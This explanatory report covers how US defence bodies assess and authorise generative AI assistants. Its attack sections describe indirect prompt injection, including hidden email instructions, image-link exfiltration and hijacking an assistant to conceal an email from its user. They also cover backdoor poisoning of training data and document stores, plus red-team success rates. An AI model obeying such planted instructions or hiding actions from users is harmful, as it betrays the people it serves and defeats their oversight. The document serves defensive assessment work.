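DoD expects teams to assess "algorithms and data" against controls such as code review, and puts an X for SA-11(1) in the model column. An assessor can truthfully fill that box with a clean scan of the code that runs the model, and a reader of the package might then think somebody has inspected the model itself.

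SC-24 requires a system to fail into a state its owner chose beforehand. A missile launcher that loses power should end up safe, and a server that crashes should restart with its access rules in force. DoD assigns this control to the model alone, in both development and deployment, but this kind of failure barely applies to a language model. Its weights do not change when it answers, and it stops if the server stops. False output looks like any other output and raises no error that a program could detect.

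The useful versions of the control are implemented in the host. If the filter stops responding, the assistant should withhold its answer instead of sending it unfiltered. If the search finds no documents, the assistant should tell the user so instead of letting the model answer from its training data. An assessor can test both in an afternoon. Both are worth having, but they do not address the most common failure of a language model, which is a confident wrong answer while every part of the system is working.

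### MITRE's mapping and NIST's overlays

Two other projects map the same catalogue of controls to AI. *SAFE-AI* divides a system into four elements, where DoD has two columns. The elements are the environment (network, computing and storage), the platform (operating system and application software), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. Every risk has to be addressed in at least one element, and the advice on a control can differ between them. For integrity, that might mean checking disk images, software libraries, weights and training files separately. Documents that an assistant retrieves while running fit this scheme less well, because MITRE's definition of AI data covers only training and tuning.

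MITRE changes only three of the RMF's seven steps: prepare, select and assess. Much of the report guides assessors with sets of interview questions and answers. Its threat tables also cover residual risk, which remains after the controls are in place. Kressel and colleagues see a particular need for this guidance because assessors trained on conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI. They treat fairness, explainability and reliability as outside security, so the report does not settle who should judge the assistant's wrong summaries. The report is MITRE's own advice, not government policy.

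NIST's project is a set of control overlays. An overlay is a complete set of controls, extensions and guidance that someone has adapted from a standard list for a particular purpose, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines it. NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
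- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- single AI agents;
- several agents working together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST originally hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had an annotated outline for predictive AI and planned a full draft by the end of June. On 20 October 2026 the newest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. The main change was to the title, because an executive order of 29 September had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The volume on generative AI is third in the planned order, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

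The owner of the staff assistant therefore has no NIST overlay to use, but the outline gives a fair idea of NIST's method. It assumes a system rated moderate, with the standard controls for that rating already in place, and lists only the controls that need something extra because of AI. That makes it much easier to use than DoD's table, where ordinary items such as logon notices and wireless access take up many of the rows. NIST also links each control it has worked out to numbered attacks in its own catalogue, which DoD does not do. The catalogue is still unsettled, because in November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

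The outline has full text for 11 controls, including AC-6, and names several dozen more for possible inclusion, among them CM-3, SI-7, SI-15 and SR-4. It omits AC-4, SA-11(1) and SC-24, but NIST says the selection is incomplete, so the omissions may not be deliberate. Still, where DoD has static code analysis (SA-11(1)), NIST's candidates include threat modelling and penetration testing. Where DoD has failure in a known state (SC-24), they include a control on fail-safe procedures. These alternatives seem better suited to a component whose code reveals so little about it.

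NIST's proposed control SA-15(1), on quality metrics, would go further than anything in DoD's guide. The draft says that organisations are not expected to deploy models that miss the metrics they have set. If NIST carries this over to generative AI, the security assessment would cover the staff assistant's error rate of one summary in twenty, though the headquarters would still decide what rate is acceptable.

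Other parts of the outline will not transfer as easily. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as defenders do against attacks on databases. That is reasonable for a model that receives readings from a truck's engine sensors. But an assistant receives ordinary sentences, so this check may miss a planted instruction such as "leave out the objection", which contains no system command.

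### The policy that Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) goes further than an optional guide by requiring the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI systems and the models in them. The section, part of the same defence act as section 1533, became law on 18 December 2025 and set a 180-day deadline of 16 June 2026.

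The policy has to address seven named threats, including prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and model serialization attacks (hiding harmful code in a model file). DoD's threat tables mention extraction and injection in general but not jailbreaks or harmful code in model files. The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, staff training, the adoption of industry frameworks, and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

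The act separately ordered a review of DoD's existing practice, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern, and identify gaps in DoD's current measures.

No published policy under section 1512 has been found. DoD may have issued one without publicity or on its restricted website, and reports to congressional committees often stay unpublished. The nearest public equivalent is the September software instruction. MeriTalk reports that it treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human review of AI-generated changes to security-critical functions. Its AI rules are about writing software, so they would not help an assessor with the staff assistant. Until a wider policy appears, the assessor has only Appendix B to work from.

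### Whether a control list gives false assurance

Some critics argue that control lists reassure officials about the wrong thing. An owner could implement every control in Appendix B and still have an assistant that misleads its users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, an article on a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, makes the same point, that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

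The listed controls do, however, secure everything around the model, where most of the damage would happen. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the security of an AI system as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure it runs on, and treats the existing controls as a foundation for managing its risks by methods similar to those for other software. For example, if a hostile email instructs the staff assistant to forward the exercise plan to an outside address, the model may well try to comply, but it has no means of sending mail. This control works even though nobody can predict how the model will respond.

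The reply is convincing for harm that has to cross a boundary, such as stolen documents, altered records or unauthorised messages, but not for harm done by the words alone, such as a summary that omits the main objection. An official could therefore reasonably rely on the list for an assistant that drafts routine letters for someone to check, but should rely on it much less for one whose summaries are read instead of the papers.

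DoD's way of recording risk adds to the problem. A plan of action and milestones suits a faulty software library, which has a repair date, but nobody can give a date by which a language model will stop following planted instructions. A system owner who admits that SC-24 has no real test for the model may be opening an entry that can never be closed, and can avoid this by writing "met by the host". If the assessor then reports that 118 of 120 controls are in place, the authorising official cannot tell that some of the 118 were never tested on the model.

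A better package would show, for each control, whether the assessor tested the host, the model or only the documents. It would list SA-11(1) and SC-24 as untested for the model and describe the remaining risk in a sentence or two, in the style of *SAFE-AI*. The Tailoring Guide does not prevent this. It would take the assessor perhaps an extra day, and the official would have to accept in writing a risk with no repair date.

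## Attacks on generative models and what testing can show

An assessor has to know how attackers target a language model and how often they succeed before describing the staff assistant's remaining risk in a sentence or two. DoD's list of deployment threats includes most of the attacks but doesn't explain how they work. Few of them require a flaw in the host's software, and they enter the system at different points, so they need different safeguards.

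### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, a user types something that makes the model disregard its system prompt, for example by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users work against the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. By these definitions, direct injection by a legitimate user is usually a jailbreak.

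The user types the attack into the assistant's web page, where the host's ordinary safeguards are strong. The user has logged in under their own name, and the logs record what they typed. If the search program runs with the user's access rights, a successful attack gives them no document that they could not already open. The attack may still reveal the system prompt, so the owner should keep passwords and other secrets out of that prompt.

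An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without an account on the system. An outsider emails someone at the headquarters and includes an instruction for any AI system that reads the message, perhaps in white text on a white background. The mail server's virus scanner lets the email through because it contains no harmful code. Days later, the recipient asks the assistant which messages need an answer this week. The mail connector fetches the email, the host adds it to the model's input along with the system prompt and the question, and the model may follow the planted instruction.

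In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, describes this mixing of instructions and data as an old security problem in a new form. An input filter can look for planted instructions, but like the output filter that looks for home addresses, it misses some and flags harmless text. Least privilege takes effect only after the model has followed the instruction.

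### Poisoned training data and document stores

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training, long before the headquarters buys it. The Department of Defense describes three ways to do this: adding data to the training set, changing data or labels already in it, and altering the learning process. The result may be a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then do what the attacker trained it to do.

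In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal prose, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

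The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. Commercial models learn largely from the public web, where one person could plausibly publish 250 documents.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and even with a similar phrase, so an assessor who did not know the exact phrase would have found nothing wrong.

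The evidence has limits, though. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a trigger that makes an agent steal files might take more documents. The experiments did not test whether triggers planted early survive suppliers' later safety training, and previous studies disagree on this. Further training on clean text weakened one of the triggers. The leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion weights, although nothing in the results suggests that greater size protects them.

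Few existing safeguards help with a poisoned commercial model, since fingerprints, code scans and the usual training records would not reveal the 250 documents. Kressel and colleagues write that most organisations will acquire models with little or no way to determine the risk of running them. An organisation that trains a model further on its own papers is in a better position, because it can control who adds to the training set and record every item.

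Poisoning a document store is easier than poisoning a model, and easier to undo. The assistant's search program typically turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieves the passages closest to the user's question. An attacker who can guess the question can write a passage similar enough to rank highly in the search. The passage might contain false information, such as a wrong date for the exercise, or a planted instruction.

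The attack comes through people who are allowed to add documents to the store, so the relevant safeguards are restricting who can add them, recording who added each one, and linking each summary to its sources. The owner can delete a bad document once someone finds it, but the headquarters would have to replace a poisoned model.

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard* reports that GenAI.mil, DoD's own platform, retrieves documents to make its answers more reliable, and that some service members worry because it includes cached Google search results by default. If it does, someone with no access to any DoD network could get text into the model's input by publishing a web page.

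### Extraction and denial of service

Extraction attacks take information out of the system, and the target may be the stored documents, the training data or the model itself.

The documents are the most exposed. Even the staff assistant, which cannot send mail, can leak them. If its web page displays images that the model refers to, a planted instruction can tell the model to include an image whose web address contains a line from a staff paper. The user's browser then sends that line to the attacker's server when it requests the image. The host should defend against this by removing outside images and links from every answer and blocking connections to unknown servers.

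Training data can leak through a model's answers to ordinary questions. Models memorise some passages and may repeat them, and an attacker can sometimes tell from the answers whether a particular record was in the training set. This matters little to the headquarters for a commercial model trained on public text, but a great deal if somebody has trained the model on intelligence reports.

An attacker can copy a model by stealing the file of weights from the server, or by sending the model many thousands of queries and training an imitation on the answers. Encryption and access control protect the weights as they would any other file. The owner can guard against copying through queries by limiting how many each account may send and monitoring for unusual use.

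Denial of service makes the assistant too slow or too expensive to use. An attacker can run up the owner's bill at almost no expense by sending short questions that produce very long answers. DoD also warns of queries designed to raise the cost of monitoring. The usual defences are caps on the length of questions and answers, quotas for each user, and spare capacity. The headquarters rated availability low, so it can tolerate an outage, but a unit relying on a translation model in the field could not.

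The host's conventional safeguards therefore work fairly well against denial of service, theft of the weights and direct injection by known users, but much less well against indirect injection and poisoned training data, which depend on how the model responds to text.

### How often the attacks succeed

CAISI tested indirect injection on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks. It ran the tests in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing planted instructions to do something else. The strongest attack already available succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

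CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using one set of tasks and measured them on another, and the success rate rose to 81 per cent. The model has long since been replaced, but the comparison is still useful because an assessor who had run only the old attacks would have reported 11 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used attacks adapted to each defence, including automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

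One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. Another puts marks around trusted text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks based on the results got past both defences more than 95 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. This assumption may be too pessimistic for a small business, but it is reasonable for a military headquarters, whose standard controls are already designed for skilled and persistent attackers.

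The largest of the three experiments was a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker must plant text in a fake marketing message that makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

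Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate as the attempts went on.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as measures of security in real use. The participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers would know as much, which makes the rates too high. But the rates are also lowered by counting every half-finished draft, because a real attacker would send only the versions that had worked in testing. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on the weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

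The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply in resistance and that more capable models were not always more resistant, so such comparisons can help buyers to choose. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An assessor who had attacks that worked on the most resistant models could therefore use them as a demanding test for any other model.

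### What military red teams have published

A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as an enemy would, in order to improve its defences. DoD has run red-team exercises on generative AI but has published little about the results.

The CDAO and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran a pilot on two possible medical uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three well-known language models on fictional cases. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics. DoD did not name the models, even to the participants, who could otherwise have been influenced by a familiar brand.

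The figure of 800 is of very little use to an authorising official, because DoD has not said how many conversations it came from, how serious the findings were, or how they divided between the models. The participants were medical staff looking for bad answers in their own field, which is a good way to find errors and bias but a poor test of how well the models would resist a hostile intelligence service. The more lasting products may be the test datasets that DoD planned to build from the exercise for judging future suppliers, and a playbook for other parts of DoD that want to run their own exercises.

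The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DoD's agency for high-risk research, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. It is unclear how well the attacks would work in a real operation. SABER is meant to find out by building a red team to serve as a model for others and having it attack AI systems in realistic exercises.

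The 24-month schedule begins with four months of planning, then nine months of exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The team then repeats the exercises with drones and writes up its methods. DARPA does not appear to have published results, and it is probably too early for them. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, and in May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million.

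SABER's results will also have limited relevance to the staff assistant. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing generative models, and that DARPA was interested in "classic machine learning" built into battlefield systems, such as the software that steers a vehicle. But his criticism of existing tests does apply to the assistant. He argues that testers concentrate too much on the model and neglect the sensors, data links and other parts through which an enemy could reach it. In the staff assistant, those parts are the mail connector and the document store.

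### What a clean test result is worth

Without published military results, the authorising official has to rely on the headquarters' own tests. Suppose the testers find that a planted instruction succeeds once in 1,000 tries, or 0.1 per cent, a fifth of the lowest rate in the competition. Suppose also that outsiders send the headquarters 5,000 hostile documents a year, about one every three weeks for each of its 300 users, and that the assistant reads them all.

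The chance that a single document fails is 0.999. The chance that all 5,000 fail is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.007. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 99.3 per cent, and the official should expect about five successes. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other rates and volumes.

| Success rate per document | 100 documents | 1,000 documents | 5,000 documents |
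|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

If the testers try 1,000 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, all 1,000 attacks would fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent would produce, on average, 15 successes from 5,000 hostile documents.

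If no attack succeeds in a run of tests, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a success. An official who wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of even one success in 5,000 documents needs a rate below about one in 97,500, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 292,000 such tests. This is more than all the attempts in the competition, which were divided among 13 models. Automated tools could run that many tests, but the testers would struggle to devise that many distinct attacks.

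The calculation also assumes that every hostile document has the same, independent chance of success, but real attacks come in groups of similar attempts. CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. Counting a task as a success if any try worked raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance, the rate would have been almost 100 per cent. Some tasks evidently fail nearly every time, while others succeed easily. If most of the 5,000 documents are copies of a single template, the headquarters may see no successes in one year and dozens in the next, even though the average over many years is still five.

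A more serious problem is that the limit of 0.3 per cent applies only to attacks like those in the test. Statistics can account for chance in drawing the sample, but not for an enemy who studies the assistant and writes a new attack. CAISI's figure of 11 per cent was accurate for the old attacks, but new ones succeeded about seven times as often. The limit also applies only to the model version and settings that were tested.

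Besides a pass rate, the test report should give the official the number of attacks, who wrote them, whether they were written for this model and its filters, and how often the testers repeated each one. It should also separate the results by consequence. CAISI's average of 57 per cent covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, and an official would accept very different rates for the two.

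### Why there is no patch

An administrator can permanently repair an outdated software library, like the one in the assistant's mail connector. A known flaw in a common library has a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A scanner recognises the faulty version, an administrator installs the repaired one, and another scan confirms the change. The attack that used the flaw then no longer works, however many times someone tries it.

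In prompt injection, a model follows planted instructions through the same learned ability that makes it follow the user's instructions, so the supplier has no faulty line of code to replace and cannot simply remove the ability. The supplier can train the model to resist known wordings, which lowers the attack's success rate, but another wording may still work. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on this kind of training.

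Changing suppliers does not remove the weakness either. Dziemian and colleagues found that one attack template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. They suspect a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

Like generative models, conventional software contains flaws that nobody has discovered, and an authorising official has never been able to rule out a new one. The owner of conventional software can close a flaw once somebody discovers it, but prompt injection has been public knowledge for years and every model tested is still vulnerable to it.

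Resistance to attacks does improve. Of the attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 16 per cent worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably overstates the newer model's resistance, because nobody had written attacks specifically for it. Even so, an official has good reason to prefer a more resistant model, since fewer attacks succeed and attackers have to try more often, which gives defenders more chances to notice them.

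### Containing the harm

Many security engineers draw a different conclusion from these experiments. If some attacks will always succeed, the official should worry less about the success rate and more about what a hijacked model can do. Dziemian and colleagues take this view and call for systems that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from determining the system's actions.

An assessor can test this approach without statistics by replacing the model with a simple program that produces the worst requests anyone can think of, and checking how the host responds. In the staff assistant, a request to send mail should fail because the account has no permission to send. A request for a document that the user may not open should fail in the search program, and an image with an outside address should be removed from the answer before the page displays it. Each check gives the same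 result every time, and the results remain valid when the supplier releases a new model, provided the host stays the same.

Containment works poorly when the harmful action is one the system needs permission to perform. In the email scenario, an assistant that sorts messages must be able to mark them as read. The attacker used that permission on the wrong message, and the user saw a normal summary. Stricter permissions would have prevented the attack only by making the assistant less useful, and this problem grows as agents get more tools.

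The staff assistant has read-only access, so it cannot mark the message as read, but it can still leave the message out of its summary. A user who opens the original can catch the omission, but few people will check often if the summaries usually seem right. The entry in the assistant's security package might read: "Instructions planted in mail or documents will sometimes succeed. They can make a summary false or incomplete, but they cannot make the assistant send or change anything, or show users documents they are not allowed to open."

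## How a commercial model is approved for military use

The headquarters could run its own copy of a language model, but using one that a company hosts is simpler. DoD already had a route for approving commercial cloud services such as storage and email, and it now uses the same route for commercial language models.

### From a civilian authorisation to a military one

Approval starts outside DoD with FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies assess cloud services. An accredited outside firm tests the service against a standard list of controls, and the results go into a repository that agencies share. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs DoD's shared networks, starts from this evidence. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), DoD accepts a civilian agency's authorisation only if a FedRAMP-accredited firm did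 the assessment.

The company then has to meet extra DoD controls, a stage known as FedRAMP+. For example, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for organisations that buy cloud services, requires an administrator's account to lock after three failed logins until another administrator unlocks it. Data has to stay under US jurisdiction, and administrators have to be US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents. The guide also includes SC-24, the fail-safe control that has no clear test for a language model.

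If the service passes, DISA's authorising official grants a provisional authorisation, which DISA defines as an acknowledgement of risk. It lets the company host DoD work but does not approve any particular use of the service. Each authorisation covers one service, not everything the company sells. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists an authorisation at Impact Level 5 for Google Cloud and another at Impact Level 4 for Workspace, Google's office software. Customers of both must use a particular security configuration and support plan.

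A firm that builds an AI service on another company's cloud inherits the cloud's safeguards, but its own software still needs a provisional authorisation. If that cloud loses its authorisation, the AI service may lose its own. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and says it will first work with the company to fix the problem.

Finally, the organisation that wants to use the service must get its own ATO. It writes a business case, chooses an Impact Level, registers the network connections, names the team that will defend the system and takes the whole system through the RMF. The authorising official must start from the provisional authorisation but still has to judge the risk to the mission, including any remaining risk in the company's service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its provisional authorisation as a way to shorten this stage.

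The contract has to cover what happens when someone puts the wrong data into the service. If an officer pastes a Secret paragraph into the unclassified staff assistant, copies may remain in the chat history, logs and backups on the company's disks. DISA therefore wants DoD to hold the encryption keys, so that DoD can make the copies unreadable by destroying a key, without the company's help. If the service cannot work that way, the organisation has to analyse the risk with the data owners, and its authorising official has to accept it.

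Some details may have changed since these two guides came out in January 2025. Knox Systems, which sells help with the process, mentions a newer release from December 2025 on its page *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026).

### What each Impact Level allows

DISA's guide defines four levels. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

| Level | Data allowed | Security baseline | Who shares the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
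| IL2 | Public information, and some non-public information that is not CUI | Moderate | Anyone, including the public |
| IL4 | CUI and other non-public mission data | Moderate | US government bodies and firms that support them |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | High | Federal agencies, or DoD alone |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High | Federal agencies, or DoD alone, on dedicated equipment |

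The staff assistant, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity, would fit at IL4. Its owner may still choose IL5, and the authorising official may decide that exercise plans need more protection than ordinary CUI.

Impact levels sort data by the harm its loss would cause. A service at IL5 has met a demanding standard for keeping outsiders from the data, but evidence about the model's behaviour must still come from the model's Assess Only review.

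### GenAI.mil

DoD launched GenAI.mil, a single website for commercial AI tools, on 9 December 2025. The first tool was a government version of Google's Gemini. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the service in a memorandum that described it as authorised for CUI.

The launch surprised many of its intended users. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens. Fortune (2026), citing DefenseScoop, described the rollout as hasty. According to the official news report *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), some Pentagon staff wondered whether the pop-up was a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email from Hegseth reassured them.

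The Navy then ordered all its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memorandum of 28 January that set this deadline. It also gave the organisations 15 days to report every generative AI tool they were using or planning to use, on both classified and unclassified systems. The memorandum allows CUI on the platform but forbids personally identifiable information and protected health information. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* sets the same limits.

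These bans apply even though much personal information is itself CUI and IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data. DISA warns that some kinds of CUI may need a further assessment, for example for privacy, before they can go into an authorised cloud, and the organisation that uses the service can set stricter limits than the level does. The bans would affect the staff assistant because it reads mail and leave details, which are full of names, addresses and medical appointments. A Navy headquarters that wanted the same functions could not simply move them to GenAI.mil.

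A ban of this kind also depends on users obeying it, because no filter catches everything.

### ChatGPT, Grok and the months of testing

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join the platform. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, OpenAI expected in June to launch in early July, pending certification for CUI and IL5. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both launched on the platform on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that DoD accredited both at IL5.

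The fullest public account of the testing is in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), which relies mostly on one anonymous former defence official who had taken part in such tests and called the process "arduous". To build the environment, DISA finds computing power, tracks users and their security conditions, assembles the data the model will draw on, and anticipates what people will ask. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive systems, looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. A serving official said engineers had kept the military version separate from the commercial one. OpenAI told Military Times that data on GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and does not train its public models.

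Two agencies examined the host, and one also considered that the model itself might misbehave, which is more than a control list would require. But none of these accounts gives the number of attacks, the share that succeeded or the rate at which a model would have failed. They also leave open whether the testers wrote new attacks for ChatGPT and Grok or reused old ones, which were far weaker in CAISI's experiment. DoD may have this information in the authorisation package, but such packages are rarely public. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether seven months of work produced strong evidence about the model or mainly secured the server.

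The approval also leaves open what people may do with the tools. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that DoD's announcement mentioned planning without specifying whether that included military operations. Asked about intelligence analysis, targeting and the use of force, an official answered that the tools were certified for CUI at IL5, which concerns the data they may handle rather than how they may be used. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want to use the platform's models for combat, but an intention stated to a reporter is a weaker limit than a condition in an ATO.

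### Classified networks

*OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to deploy its models on classified networks. NOTUS reports that in May DoD announced a wider effort to put advanced commercial models on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The planned uses were more closely tied to warfare than those of GenAI.mil, and included combining data, tracking a battlefield and supporting commanders' decisions.

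DISA does not define IL7. Its impact levels go up to Secret, and other DoD rules cover higher classifications. IL7 is presumably a label for Top Secret systems.

Approval is harder at these levels because the equipment has to be physically dedicated. At IL6, a company needs a government contract and infrastructure that no commercial customer uses, and it has to install each model there. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud, which has no connection to outside networks.

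Isolation blocks some attacks, since a stranger cannot email a planted instruction to a Secret network. But analysts on classified networks read captured documents and intercepted messages, and an enemy who expects a language model to summarise these could hide instructions to the model in them.

### Reciprocity and the NIPRGPT dispute

Reciprocity is meant to save the next organisation from repeating this work. It is easiest with less sensitive data. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) lets any DoD system that handles only IL2 data use any service on FedRAMP's approved list. Similarly, a provisional authorisation for more sensitive data lets many organisations rely on one DISA assessment.

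Approval often fails when one military service has to accept another's authorisation to operate (ATO). The best-documented case in generative AI is NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory launched in June 2024 for unclassified work. The Air Force wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into public chatbots, and about 700,000 people across DoD eventually used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks on 17 April 2025.

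Two Army officials confirmed the block on the record. Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud management agency, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the decision was his. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that the Army had also blocked other early government chatbots.

Their reasons went beyond security. Garciga said that the security posture "wasn't where we felt comfortable", especially for personal information and sensitive contract data. Chiulli spoke mostly about governance. An Army survey had shown soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk, and NIPRGPT's home page carried so many instructions that users might not know what they were allowed to do. The Army also needed to keep records that it could produce on public request, and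 it doubted that the Air Force would pay for a free service indefinitely. Neither official mentioned a breach or a specific technical flaw.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that NIPRGPT had an ATO at IL5 and met the requirements for national security systems, and that a certified DoD red team had extensively tested both its infrastructure and its models. The Air Force cleared the FAQ for release in July, almost three months after the Army blocked NIPRGPT, so it may be partly a reply to the Army. The FAQ also lists personal information among the data that users must not enter.

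Both services could be right, because the Air Force had authorised a system on the assumption that nobody would put personal information into it, and the Army had evidence that its soldiers did not follow such rules. Chiulli doubted that more guidance would help, because "Soldiers will soldier" and use whatever website they can reach.

Reciprocity is generally weaker for generative AI because a chatbot's risk depends heavily on what people type into it, and an official who relies on another's security package has different users. The package's information about servers, accounts and filters still transfers well. The problem is much smaller for an accounting program, which accepts only the kinds of data it has fields for.

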